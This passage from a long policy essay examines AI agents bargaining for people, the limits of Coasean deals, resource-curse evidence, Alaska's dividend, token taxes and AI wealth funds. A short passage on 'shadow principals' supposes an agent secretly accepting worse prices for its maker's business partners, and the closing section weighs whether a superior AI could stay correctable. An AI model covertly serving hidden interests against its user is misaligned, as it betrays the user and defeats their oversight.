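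Krier's argument does work when people's own asking prices don't determine how much they are paid. Suppose the developer needs any two of three similar plots, buys the two cheapest, and pays each of their owners the third owner's asking price. An owner who asked for more could lose the sale but could never raise the payment. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results showing that trade comes close to full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. But when one building would shade several neighbours, the developer can't replace one neighbour with another, so they are not rival sellers.

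### When talk is free but information is private

A better rule for the club would help, but no rule could solve the problem completely. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this for one buyer and one seller in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, either may walk away, and no outsider adds money. If the possible values overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a sale makes sense, every rule will miss some sales that would have benefited both sides.

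The reason is that each side tries to get a better price. Suppose the object's value to each side is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the object at 40 does best to ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 does best to offer about 48. They don't trade, although a sale would have created a gain of 20.

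When both sides bargain this way, with values between 0 and 100, they trade only if the object is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rule achieves a larger average gain. The average gain is about 14.1 per pair, compared with 16.7 if every worthwhile sale took place, so the best rule captures about 84% of the possible gain. It misses 44% of worthwhile sales, but those are the sales with the smallest gains. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to pay an average of 16.7 per pair, which equals the entire average gain from those sales.

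Ending most quarrels about noise would be worth losing 16% of the gains. Faster negotiation would not recover the lost gains, because a seller's agent has the same reason to ask for too much as the seller does. Agents could instead exchange evidence, such as a doctor's note about a child's asthma. But if the developer's agent knew a resident's true minimum, it would offer exactly that, so residents have good reason to keep the information private. Krier suggests using cryptography to protect people's preferences, but encryption does not prevent people from exaggerating them.

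Regular dealings between neighbours might help more. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of AI agents that write their own contracts, points out that bargaining over several resources leaves more room for mutual gain than splitting a single sum. A neighbour who bargains over a hundred small matters a year also can't plausibly claim that every one is unbearable.

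Large groups make the problem much worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, analyse yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's consent. If each person's gain or loss is known only to that person and is independent of the others', the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the proposal is worthwhile.

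Suppose a building would cost each of 100 residents somewhere between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Their losses would total about 5,000, and the building is worth 8,000 to the developer, so the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But with so many residents, one person's claim has little effect on whether it goes ahead. Everyone therefore claims close to 100, the total comes to nearly 10,000, and the developer gives up. The developer could offer everyone 80, but about 20 residents would lose more than that, and any one of them could refuse.

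The residents could avoid this problem by giving up their vetoes in advance. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe rules, found earlier by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, that approve every worthwhile deal without a subsidy but leave some people expecting to lose once they know what the deal is worth to them. Residents might accept such a rule if they joined the club before any developer appeared, when each could expect to gain on average. But a club that can hold members to a deal they now regret is a small government, so its members would need votes and a way to appeal, like the irrigators of Valencia.

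Another option is to stop asking people what they would lose. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes payments that depend on how far someone's actions differ from the market average and on a public measure of the overall outcome. A factory that pollutes more than average would pay more if the damage turned out to be severe, and nobody would have to reveal private information. This is attractive for pollution, but it needs somebody with the authority to make the factory take part.

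### Taxing the prices people name

Krier expects some homeowners to name absurd prices to block a project. He suggests a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger, under which owners declare what their property is worth and pay tax on that figure. An owner who declared a value of $10 million to block a project would owe $100,000 a year at a rate of 1%. In the usual version, anyone may also buy the property at the declared price, which discourages owners from declaring too little.

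Suppose a garden is worth 60 to its owner. One possible buyer turns up each year, and the garden's value to that buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner pays the tax whether or not the garden sells.

| Yearly tax on the declared price | Best price for the owner to declare |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 |
| 20% | 70 |
| 40% | 60 |
| 60% | 50 |

Honesty is this owner's best choice only if the tax is 40%, because there is a 40% chance that a buyer will value the garden at more than 60. If the garden were worth 80 to the owner, the tax would have to be 20%. No single rate makes every owner honest, but a moderate tax reduces exaggeration.

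The tax also charges people the same whether their attachment is sincere or a bluff. A pensioner who has lived somewhere for forty years, and would not leave for any ordinary price, must either pay a large tax for saying so or risk losing the house. A rich neighbour could afford to exaggerate for years. The tax also couldn't work in a purely voluntary club, because the members it was meant to restrain would resign.

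Krier would also make people who block a project compensate anyone who loses out as a result, such as tenants who would have moved into the new flats. These tenants rarely come to planning meetings, and many don't know that they have lost anything. Agents could find them and speak up for them, which would correct a bias in local politics. But the tenants would have as much reason to exaggerate their losses as the homeowners. The rule would also take away homeowners' right to block a project without paying, so whoever makes it would settle much of the dispute before any agent starts bargaining.

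### What happened when AI agents traded

AI agents can already handle simple deals. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned, but most people were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

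Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which each agent had a 50% chance of using a weaker model. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, the stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65 and the weaker one sold it for $38. People rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 participants who had the stronger model in one market and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

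The participants were volunteers spending their employer's money on used goods, and no bystanders had to agree to the deals. The experiment shows that agents can carry out ordinary trades, but it doesn't test how they would negotiate a project that anyone on a street could block.

Imas and Krishnan made coordination harder by giving each AI agent one good and the goal of getting another. Small groups could barter, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. The researchers then let agents write IOUs, but none came to be used as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why money would be useful. Once the researchers introduced money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent reached its goal. Newer models might barter better, but these agents needed an institution designed by someone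 else, even though the rules let them talk to each other.

Easier communication also creates problems. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to make searching and negotiating much easier, partly because an agent can pursue many negotiations at once and never gets impatient. But if everyone's agent sends a tailored application for every job, employers have more to read and find it harder to tell who really wants to work for them. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* similarly warns that more bargaining brings more coordination problems. A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site argued that some effort is useful because it shows how much people care. For example, a council that receives 50 handwritten complaints about a bar knows that people cared enough to write them, which it could not infer from 5,000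 automatic ones.

People may also have to give up control to get the best results. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI that advises people in a bargaining game, AI that coaches them, and AI that bargains in their place. It reports an advantage for the AI that bargained alone, and examines whether people's choices weakened the AI's proposals in the other two cases. If the advantage holds outside the laboratory, people who approve every deal themselves will tend to do worse than neighbours who don't.

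### Rights, wealth and publicly funded agents

Somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and that decision can change the outcome as well as who pays. Suppose a nightclub earns 100 from playing loud music. If a tenant next door has a right to quiet and would not sell it for less than 200, the tenant gets to sleep. If the nightclub has a right to make noise, the tenant would have to pay at least 100 to stop it, so the music continues if the tenant has only 20 to spare. Bargaining is free in both cases, but the outcome differs because the tenant is poor, which violates one of Medema's conditions.

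Krier accepts this, and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. He would start with the rights the law already grants and leave changes to democratic politics. In the 2026 podcast *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Benzell and Fradkin pressed him on how this would work for noise. Krier suggested keeping an 11 pm curfew but using it to decide who has to pay, so that neighbours would pay for quiet before eleven and the host of a party would pay to make noise after that. He expects such schemes to take longer to arrive than agents that arrange meetings, because local councils would have to adopt them.

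A deeper objection is that some harms involve domination as well as unpaid costs. Condon's *The Chicago School's Coasean Incoherence* discusses the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni's criticism that Coase's approach leaves out this domination. If a factory keeps buying the right to pollute from people who need the money for rent, every sale is voluntary, but the poorest part of town ends up with the dirtiest air.

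Krier has two good replies. First, agents could bring 10,000 poor residents together almost instantly to demand a joint price from the factory, whereas organizing them today could take months. The residents would still have to agree on that price, which is hard in a large group. Second, he would keep some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, out of the market and give each person an equal vote on them. This would protect people who have little money, as long as the rich did not decide which questions went to a vote.

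Krier suggests that governments or charities provide a basic agent to people who can't afford a good one, much as public defenders represent people who can't pay a lawyer. Vouchers like those Sweden uses for schools could pay for help with democratic decisions, health care and education, but not with parking disputes. Alternatively, everyone could get computing credits to spend as they liked, so no official would have to decide which needs were essential. Krier thinks a mixture might work best.

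He also expects the advantage of better agents to shrink as all agents improve, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But unlike a phone, a bargaining agent competes with the one on the other side, so its advantage depends on how the two compare. In *Project Deal*, the average price was $24.18 when a stronger model sold to a weaker one, and $18.63 when both sides had the stronger model.

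Even a perfect agent can bargain only with what its user has. If AI took over most paid work, many people would have little to offer except their legal rights, such as a right to quiet or a right to block a new building. Good agents would help people get a fair price for those rights, but would not stop them from selling one right after another to cover their bills until they had nothing left to bargain with.

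### Whom the agent works for

Krier describes an agent's loyalties as nested layers, like Russian dolls. The law is the outermost layer, so no agent may help anyone commit fraud. Next come the terms of the company that provides the agent, which might forbid it to discuss certain topics. Within those limits, the agent should do whatever its user wants. Krier expects competition to push companies to serve their users well, because users will be able to switch agents very easily.

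This works only if users can tell when an agent serves them badly, and the employees with weaker agents in Anthropic's experiment mostly couldn't. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may also serve. It would be very hard to catch an agent accepting a slightly worse price from its maker's business partner. And a company would be on both sides of the bargain if the truck's agent and the family's agent both ran on its model.

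Switching agents may also be hard, since a new agent would have to learn everything the old one knew about its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which belong to the platform as rented shoes belong to the bowling alley. A platform's own agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer users towards whatever earns the platform most. Platforms could also slow down outside agents or shut them out. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to protect consumers by requiring different companies' systems to work together. Krier would give users full control of the profile an agent builds of them, which would make switching easier if they could take the profile with them.

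### Deals that nobody can be held to

Some of the most important bargains would fail even if every agent were loyal and bargaining were free. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses companies that replace workers with AI. Each company saves on wages, but the workers it dismisses then buy less, including from other companies. A deal between a company and its own staff can't fix this, because much of the harm falls on other companies. The companies could all agree to automate less, but each would do better by staying out while the others complied. The paper concludes that the basic obstacle is a lack of incentive compatibility, not transaction costs.

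This seriously limits Krier's proposal as a protection for human agency, because gradual disempowerment begins with automation. Agents might settle every dispute about noise and parking while their users lost their jobs, since nobody in those disputes could make a company hold back from automating work.

Bargains with rulers raise a similar difficulty, which Krier discusses using the economist Daron Acemoglu's term, the political Coase theorem. Citizens and rulers could in theory negotiate good policies, but nobody can force a ruler to keep a promise. A government might offer a town a yearly payment for accepting a power station, then cancel the payments once the station is running. Even if the town's agents had written a flawless contract, the government could change the law that the courts apply.

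Krier replies that agents would put prices and promises on the public record, so everyone could see when a ruler broke a promise. Automated audits could also uncover bribes and track public spending. Both would help in a country where voters can remove a government and officials obey the courts. But a government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI in place of officials and soldiers could break its promises openly, and it would probably control the auditing systems.

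## Public funds and token taxes as a replacement for wages

If AI made their work worth much less, most people would have little to bargain with, however good their agents were. Governments could tax AI companies or take a stake in them, and give people the money. This would keep people fed and housed, but they might still lose influence, because a government that gets its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens less.

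### What oil states suggest

In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer depends on wage taxes to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Because a rentier state does not need to tax wages, it has less reason to invest in its people and can afford to keep taxes low and reward its supporters.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are in fact fairly rich. This makes them more instructive about human agency, because Saudi citizens get free schooling and health care from their government but cannot vote it out of office.

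Oil states tend to be less democratic, but political scientists disagree about whether oil or something else about those states is responsible. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data that went back to 1800. They found no sign that oil holds democracy back. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had either become more democratic as a result or been unaffected.

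Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the relationship between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few Western companies took most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 per person, and five times as often as those producing at least $500.

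Andersen and Ross also point out that the 53 countries prove little by themselves. Those countries became slightly more democratic over time, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

Later research mostly supports a limited version of the resource curse. Ross (2015), reviewing hundreds of studies, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also find substantial evidence that oil stabilizes authoritarian rule, though they see no consensus that the curse exists. But Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's recent, enormous oil discovery has not changed its politics in the ways the theory predicts.

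The evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes democracies collapse. This is some comfort to countries that are already democracies. But oil only replaces a government's tax revenue. An oil state still needs people to work as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI could do much of that work too.

Oil began to hinder democracy once governments, rather than foreign companies, collected the profits, and taxing AI could have a similar effect. But leaving AI's profits with the companies would do little for people who had lost their wages. A government could tax those profits and pay some of the money directly to residents, as Alaska has done with oil money since 1982.

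### Alaska's dividend

When oil money first came in, Alaska's legislators quickly spent nearly $900 million. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals would go into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but can't spend it without another constitutional amendment. The legislature can spend the investment income, which goes into a separate account.

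By law, the dividend starts with 21% of the fund's income over the past five years, or roughly one average year's income. Half of that goes in equal shares to everyone who has lived in Alaska for a year, including children. An earlier version would have paid long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reports that payments up to 2015 ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

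The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). This is about $153,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 people due a dividend that October. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reported that they each got $1,000, plus $200 towards energy bills. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought far more then.

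The dividends cost about $600 million, or 15% of the $4 billion that the fund had set aside for the state that financial year. Most of the rest pays for public services. The fund now supplies more than half of the state's general revenue, according to its *2025 APFC Annual Report*, so larger dividends leave less money for schools and roads.

Jones and Marinescu studied whether Alaska's dividend discourages work, as many people worry unconditional payments do. Because every Alaskan gets the dividend, they combined data from other states into a mixture that closely resembled Alaska before 1982, then compared the two afterwards. The share of Alaskans with a job did not change detectably. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, though some of these people might otherwise not have worked at all.

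Earlier studies of lottery winners suggest that the extra income from Alaska's dividend should, by itself, have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think Alaskans' local spending of the money created enough jobs to offset this. In a 2017 survey, 55% of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on work. Among the rest, slightly more thought it encouraged work than thought it discouraged work.

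The study is good evidence about a modest supplement. The average family received about $3,900 a year, which is too little to live on, so the study can't show how people would behave if payments replaced their wages. Spending from the payments also couldn't create many jobs if AI did most of the work.

### The governor's veto

In 2016 Alaska's legislature followed the formula and approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. The governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of it, leaving $695.65 million. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required the votes of three quarters of its members. Each resident got $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

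A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently reserve the fund's income for dividends. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held that the amendment protected money going into the fund, but that the fund's income remained subject to the yearly budget and the governor's veto, like other spending. Alaska's constitution therefore prevents politicians from spending the principal but doesn't guarantee residents a dividend.

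There is a democratic argument for letting politicians set the dividend. The drafters of Alaska's constitution opposed reserving revenue for particular purposes because it takes decisions away from elected officials. A legislature facing a deficit may reasonably choose to fund schools over dividends, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. But if people lived on the dividend, a governor acting alone could halve their income.

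Norway leaves even more to politicians. Its oil fund, founded in 1990, holds over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). The state owns the fund and pays citizens no dividend. Governments aim to spend about 3% of its value each year through the ordinary budget, or roughly $11,700 per person. That is far more than an Alaskan's dividend, but parliament decides how to spend it.

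Norway shows that a democracy can hold enormous oil wealth and remain democratic. But it was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its government still relies on people who work and pay taxes. Nobody knows whether its parliament would be as responsive if it didn't. One advantage of Alaska's system of direct payments is that residents notice at once when their payment is halved, whereas a gradual shift in a national budget is easy to miss.

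### How much of capital's income people would need

Suppose households that live on wages earn 60 of every 100 dollars of national income, and the owners of capital, such as companies, land and machines, earn the other 40. If AI then reduces labour's share to 20 and raises capital's to 80, these households would need another 40 dollars, or half of all capital income, to get back to 60. In general, they would need a fraction (60 − *L*)/(100 − *L*) of capital income, where *L* is labour's share in percent.

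| Labour's share of income | Share of capital income that households need to keep 60% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 0% | 60% |

If the economy also tripled, households could keep their standard of living without any transfer, since 20% of the new output would equal 60% of the old. But they would still have lost influence over what the economy produces.

### Taxing tokens

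*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys taxes that governments could use to raise the money, including those on capital income, wealth, robots, AI chips and tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens their models read and write.

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on that charge. At 10%, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The money would go to the customer's country, so Argentina or Greece could collect it even if the model ran in the United States. AI companies with revenue below a threshold would not pay.

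The tax would apply only to final use. If one business sold a chatbot to another, neither would owe anything, because taxing what companies use to make their products can distort how they produce them. But a company that replaces its accountants with AI is also buying something it uses in production, and exempting that purchase would mean not taxing the automation that takes away people's wages. Irwin and colleagues also want the tax to cover companies that run models privately to avoid it, which suggests they mean to tax some business use, but they don't explain which business uses would be exempt.

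The cloud company whose computers run a model would check the AI company's token counts against its own records. If this failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount for that type of model, an idea Irwin and colleagues take from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model had generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the technical problems with the two simpler methods, so for now auditors would need access to the models themselves. Companies would resist this to protect their trade secrets.

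An AI company could cheat on a token tax by misreporting how it splits text into tokens, hiding the tokens its model used to reason, or running a cheaper model than it declared. Google owns both models and a cloud business, so it would be checking its own figures. Any business could also download an open model and run it on its own computers, which leaves no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, an international register of advanced chips, but this would help only while good models needed such chips.

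Tokens are also an unreliable measure of the work AI does. Irwin and colleagues argue against taxing computation because a company that needed half as much of it to build a website would pay half the tax while displacing just as much human work. The same objection applies to tokens, since a better model might build the website with half as many. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) makes a related criticism of token taxes proposed by the investor Mark Cuban and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow. It argues for taxing the profits from AI instead, including those that leave the country as licence fees, because income tax will bring in less as wages disappear.

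The sums involved support this criticism. Even if people spent their whole income on taxed AI services, a 10% token tax would raise less than a tenth of national income, while restoring households' share in the earlier example would take 40%. A token tax near 10% could pay for retraining or a small dividend, but it could not replace most wages.

### The public funds proposed in 2026

A government that owned part of AI companies would share in their profits without counting tokens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company calls early and exploratory, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. According to the passages quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.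 Governments and AI companies would decide together where the initial money would come from. Futurism objects that people's welfare would then depend on how well the technology industry does, though investing widely would reduce this risk.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, goes much further. It would impose a one-time tax requiring AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue to hand over half of their stock. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that an annual payout of 5% of the fund's value would give every American more than $1,000.

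Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) describes reports from July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company and wanted other AI companies to contribute as much. If all the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the fund would be a tenth the size of his and could pay about $100 a year. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in his country.

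Even Sanders's fund would pay out only about $350 billion a year, roughly 1% of American output. It would come closer to replacing wages if AI companies grew to earn a large share of all capital income. But most big companies pay shareholders far less than 5% of their value each year, so the fund might have to sell stock to pay people, which would reduce its voting power in those companies.

Those votes set the bill apart. A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use them to block decisions that hurt the public. This would give the public's representatives power over the companies as well as income from them. But citizens themselves would have no vote, and a president with a friendly Senate could fill the commission with allies.

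The federal government has been buying stakes in companies without such a fund. By October it had made 43 deals worth around $30 billion, including one for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, says in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that Congress did not approve this strategy, and compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams.

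That conflict of interest would be much worse in a country whose people lived on AI dividends. A safety rule that cut the companies' profits would also cut everyone's income, so voters might oppose it along with the companies. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies see public stakes as insurance against regulation and other threats.

### Cash, shares, computing power and data

A government could also give people something other than cash. The alternatives differ in how much say people would have over AI and how easily they could lose it.

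| What people get | What they control | What they can sell | How they can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | How they spend the money | Future payments, if the law allows it | A government cuts the payments, or prices rise |
| Individual shares | A vote in the company, if the shares carry one | The shares | They sell early, or the company fails |
| Computing power | What AI does for them | Time they don't use, if the law allows it | The provider changes its terms, or the chips become outdated |
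| A bargaining body for data | The terms on which companies use members' data | Permission to use the data | Companies find other data, or already have what they need |

Cash is the most useful form of support for someone who needs to pay the rent, but it gives them no say over the companies or the government. Shares could give them a say over the companies, though one vote among hundreds of millions matters only if people combine their votes. A trust could combine them, but its members would need the power to elect and dismiss its managers.

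In 2024, Altman suggested grants of computing power, which resemble the credits Krier would let people spend on bargaining agents. The grants would let people produce things as well as buy them. For instance, a tenants' association could pool its members' grants to check a landlord's accounts. But a grant would be worth little if the company that owned the machines could refuse the job, so people would need an enforceable right to choose their models and tasks. A person with no other income might also have to sell the whole grant to buy food.

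People have more leverage over the use of their data when they bargain as a group. A company that wants to train a medical model can do without one patient's records, so that patient can't negotiate a good price. An association of ten million patients could refuse access unless the company agreed to independent safety tests and a share of the revenue. Like a trade union, the association would have leverage only while the company needed something from its members. The company doesn't need their records again for a model it has already trained on them, and companies may increasingly train on data that other AI systems produce.

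*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests using tax revenue to compensate authors whose work companies have used for training. This would be a weaker remedy because it would pay authors for past use without letting them refuse future use.

### Flight, raids and early sale

High taxes might drive AI companies abroad, and Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms move towards lower taxes. A token tax is less vulnerable to this because it depends on where the customers are, and they stay when a company leaves. But *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* notes the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's objections that a domestic tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive and that enforcing it would require surveillance. Governments could charge foreign companies that sell AI services the same tax, though this would not cover models that people download.

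Countries that host AI companies could also retaliate. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues reply that countries could act together, and point out that the European Union passed its privacy law and AI Act despite American opposition. A small country acting alone would be less likely to succeed. It could instead buy shares in foreign companies, as Norway does. This would give the companies no reason to leave, but the country would need the money to buy the shares.

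Politicians may also raid whatever a government saves. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* recommends reserving AI revenue for the people it is meant to help, as California did in 2016 with part of its tobacco tax. Alaska's experience suggests that such a promise is safest in a constitution. Alaskans used theirs to protect their fund's principal before most of the oil money arrived, and the principal has survived for fifty years. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, and the same reasoning favours protecting the payments early.

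The payments need as much protection as the principal. For the financial year that ended in June 2026, the legislature approved none of the estimated $1.5 billion needed to adjust the principal for inflation. The fund's trustees had already called for an amendment to make such adjustments automatic, but their proposal would still leave the dividend to the legislature. A constitution could instead guarantee residents a fixed share of the fund's income and let the legislature spend the rest. In a recession, politicians would then have to cut services or raise taxes rather than reduce the dividend.

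Individual shares are harder for a government to raid, but people may sell them too soon. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers gained control of valuable businesses. If AI shares were freely tradable, someone who had just lost a job could sell theirs to pay a few months' rent and lose the income the shares would have provided for life.

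The law could forbid people from selling their shares, and cancel each share at its owner's death so that every newborn could receive one. It would also have to stop lenders from buying decades of a person's future dividends, which amounts to buying the share. These rules restrict what people may do with their own property, so someone who wanted to sell their share to pay for starting a business might reasonably resent being protected. A compromise would let people spend each year's dividend as they liked and borrow against one or two years of future payments, but never sell the share or its vote.

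## How the designs compare under four common objections

Four problems threaten every design. The first is competition, since a country that perfectly protected its citizens' AI shares could still lose ground to a rival that let AI run its companies and army without consulting anyone. Second, people may be unable to understand an AI far more capable than they are. Third, AI may shape what people want. Fourth, one person with a destructive enough weapon could ignore whatever everyone else had agreed.

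### Competition from those who leave people out

Suppose one insurer has a person check every claim and another doesn't. The second settles claims in a minute and charges less, so the first loses customers until it drops the checks or closes. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts this pressure across the economy. Companies can copy an AI system as soon as they have the computers to run it, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but they have few such obligations for AI. And when people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, so employers have fewer qualified people to choose from.

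Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defence. Even without that pressure, they would have a reason to automate, because an AI official would not build up a following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the position of people who supervise AI and finds it unstable. They keep an advantage only in tasks whose results are hard to measure, and lose each task once someone finds a way to measure its results. Automation also removes the routine work on which beginners learn, so fewer people become expert enough to check the AI. Simulated practice could train some beginners, but a company that paid for it would bear a cost its competitors avoided. Understanding the problem isn't enough to solve it, since the companies in *The AI Layoff Trap* automate too much even though they all foresee exactly how this affects workers'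 spending.

Law can remove the disadvantage if it binds everyone who competes for the same customers. If the law required every insurer to have a person check large claims, prices would rise a little, but no insurer would lose business to another. Taiwan's advertising rules worked this way, since they covered every large platform that sold ads there. This approach suits services that people use where they live, such as courts, schools and hospitals. It does much less for a manufacturer that competes with foreign companies for export orders.

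Shared standards could extend the protection to many countries. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that an alliance of countries recognize each other's rules for AI that affects culture, so that a company that meets them gains access to all of their markets. Whether companies comply would depend on how large those markets are. Suppose a company makes a profit of 20 on its worldwide sales, and following the rules everywhere would cost it 5. If it refused, it would lose the profit it makes in the alliance, so it would do better to comply only if that were more than a quarter of its total profit. The company might also run one system for the alliance and a cheaper one for everybody else, which would protect only people in the alliance.

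Competition between armies is the hardest kind to stop. An alliance can't restrain a hostile army by offering or withholding market access. Two rival states could agree to keep people in command of their weapons, but each would need to verify that the other had done so, and a state can change its software overnight.

Another approach is to require slower decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes reserving some important decisions for human deliberation even when AI decides better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never practise it. In its simulation, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as a way to contest decisions, only delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not a forecast based on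 data. A country that slowed its decisions would be more exposed to faster rivals, so it would need an alliance first.

Competition does the most damage to community-run AI, because residents can compare their town's system with a commercial one every day. It also hurts people who insist on approving every deal their bargaining agent makes. Voting rules and citizens' assemblies are less exposed because no company can sell residents a substitute for their council's decisions, though a town that decides slowly may still lose employers. Public funds suffer least because, if they invest widely enough, they own part of whichever companies win.

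### Rulers that nobody can follow

Rost argues that theories of good government share the assumption that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds, which nobody had reason to state. To test what happens without that assumption, Rost takes six conditions for legitimate authority from political theory and AI safety research. An authority that fails any of them is unacceptable. Rost applies the conditions to existing institutions, then to the example from the discussion of subsidiarity, a well-meaning superior AI with a single job.

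| Condition | What it requires | Existing case | With a far superior AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Risk scores in American criminal courts | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Others can see what it does, question it and penalize it | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
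| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power over them | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels cannot | The EU's yellow card | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

Rost thinks institutional design might repair the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. An independent body could enforce the limits of the AI's job, and several AI systems that checked one another would avoid dependence on a single one. The other two failures are harder to repair. Non-domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life, even if they never use it. Tenants whose landlord could evict them on a whim lack this freedom, however kind the landlord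 is. A better tenancy law would protect them, but no law can close the gap in ability that gives a superior AI its power.

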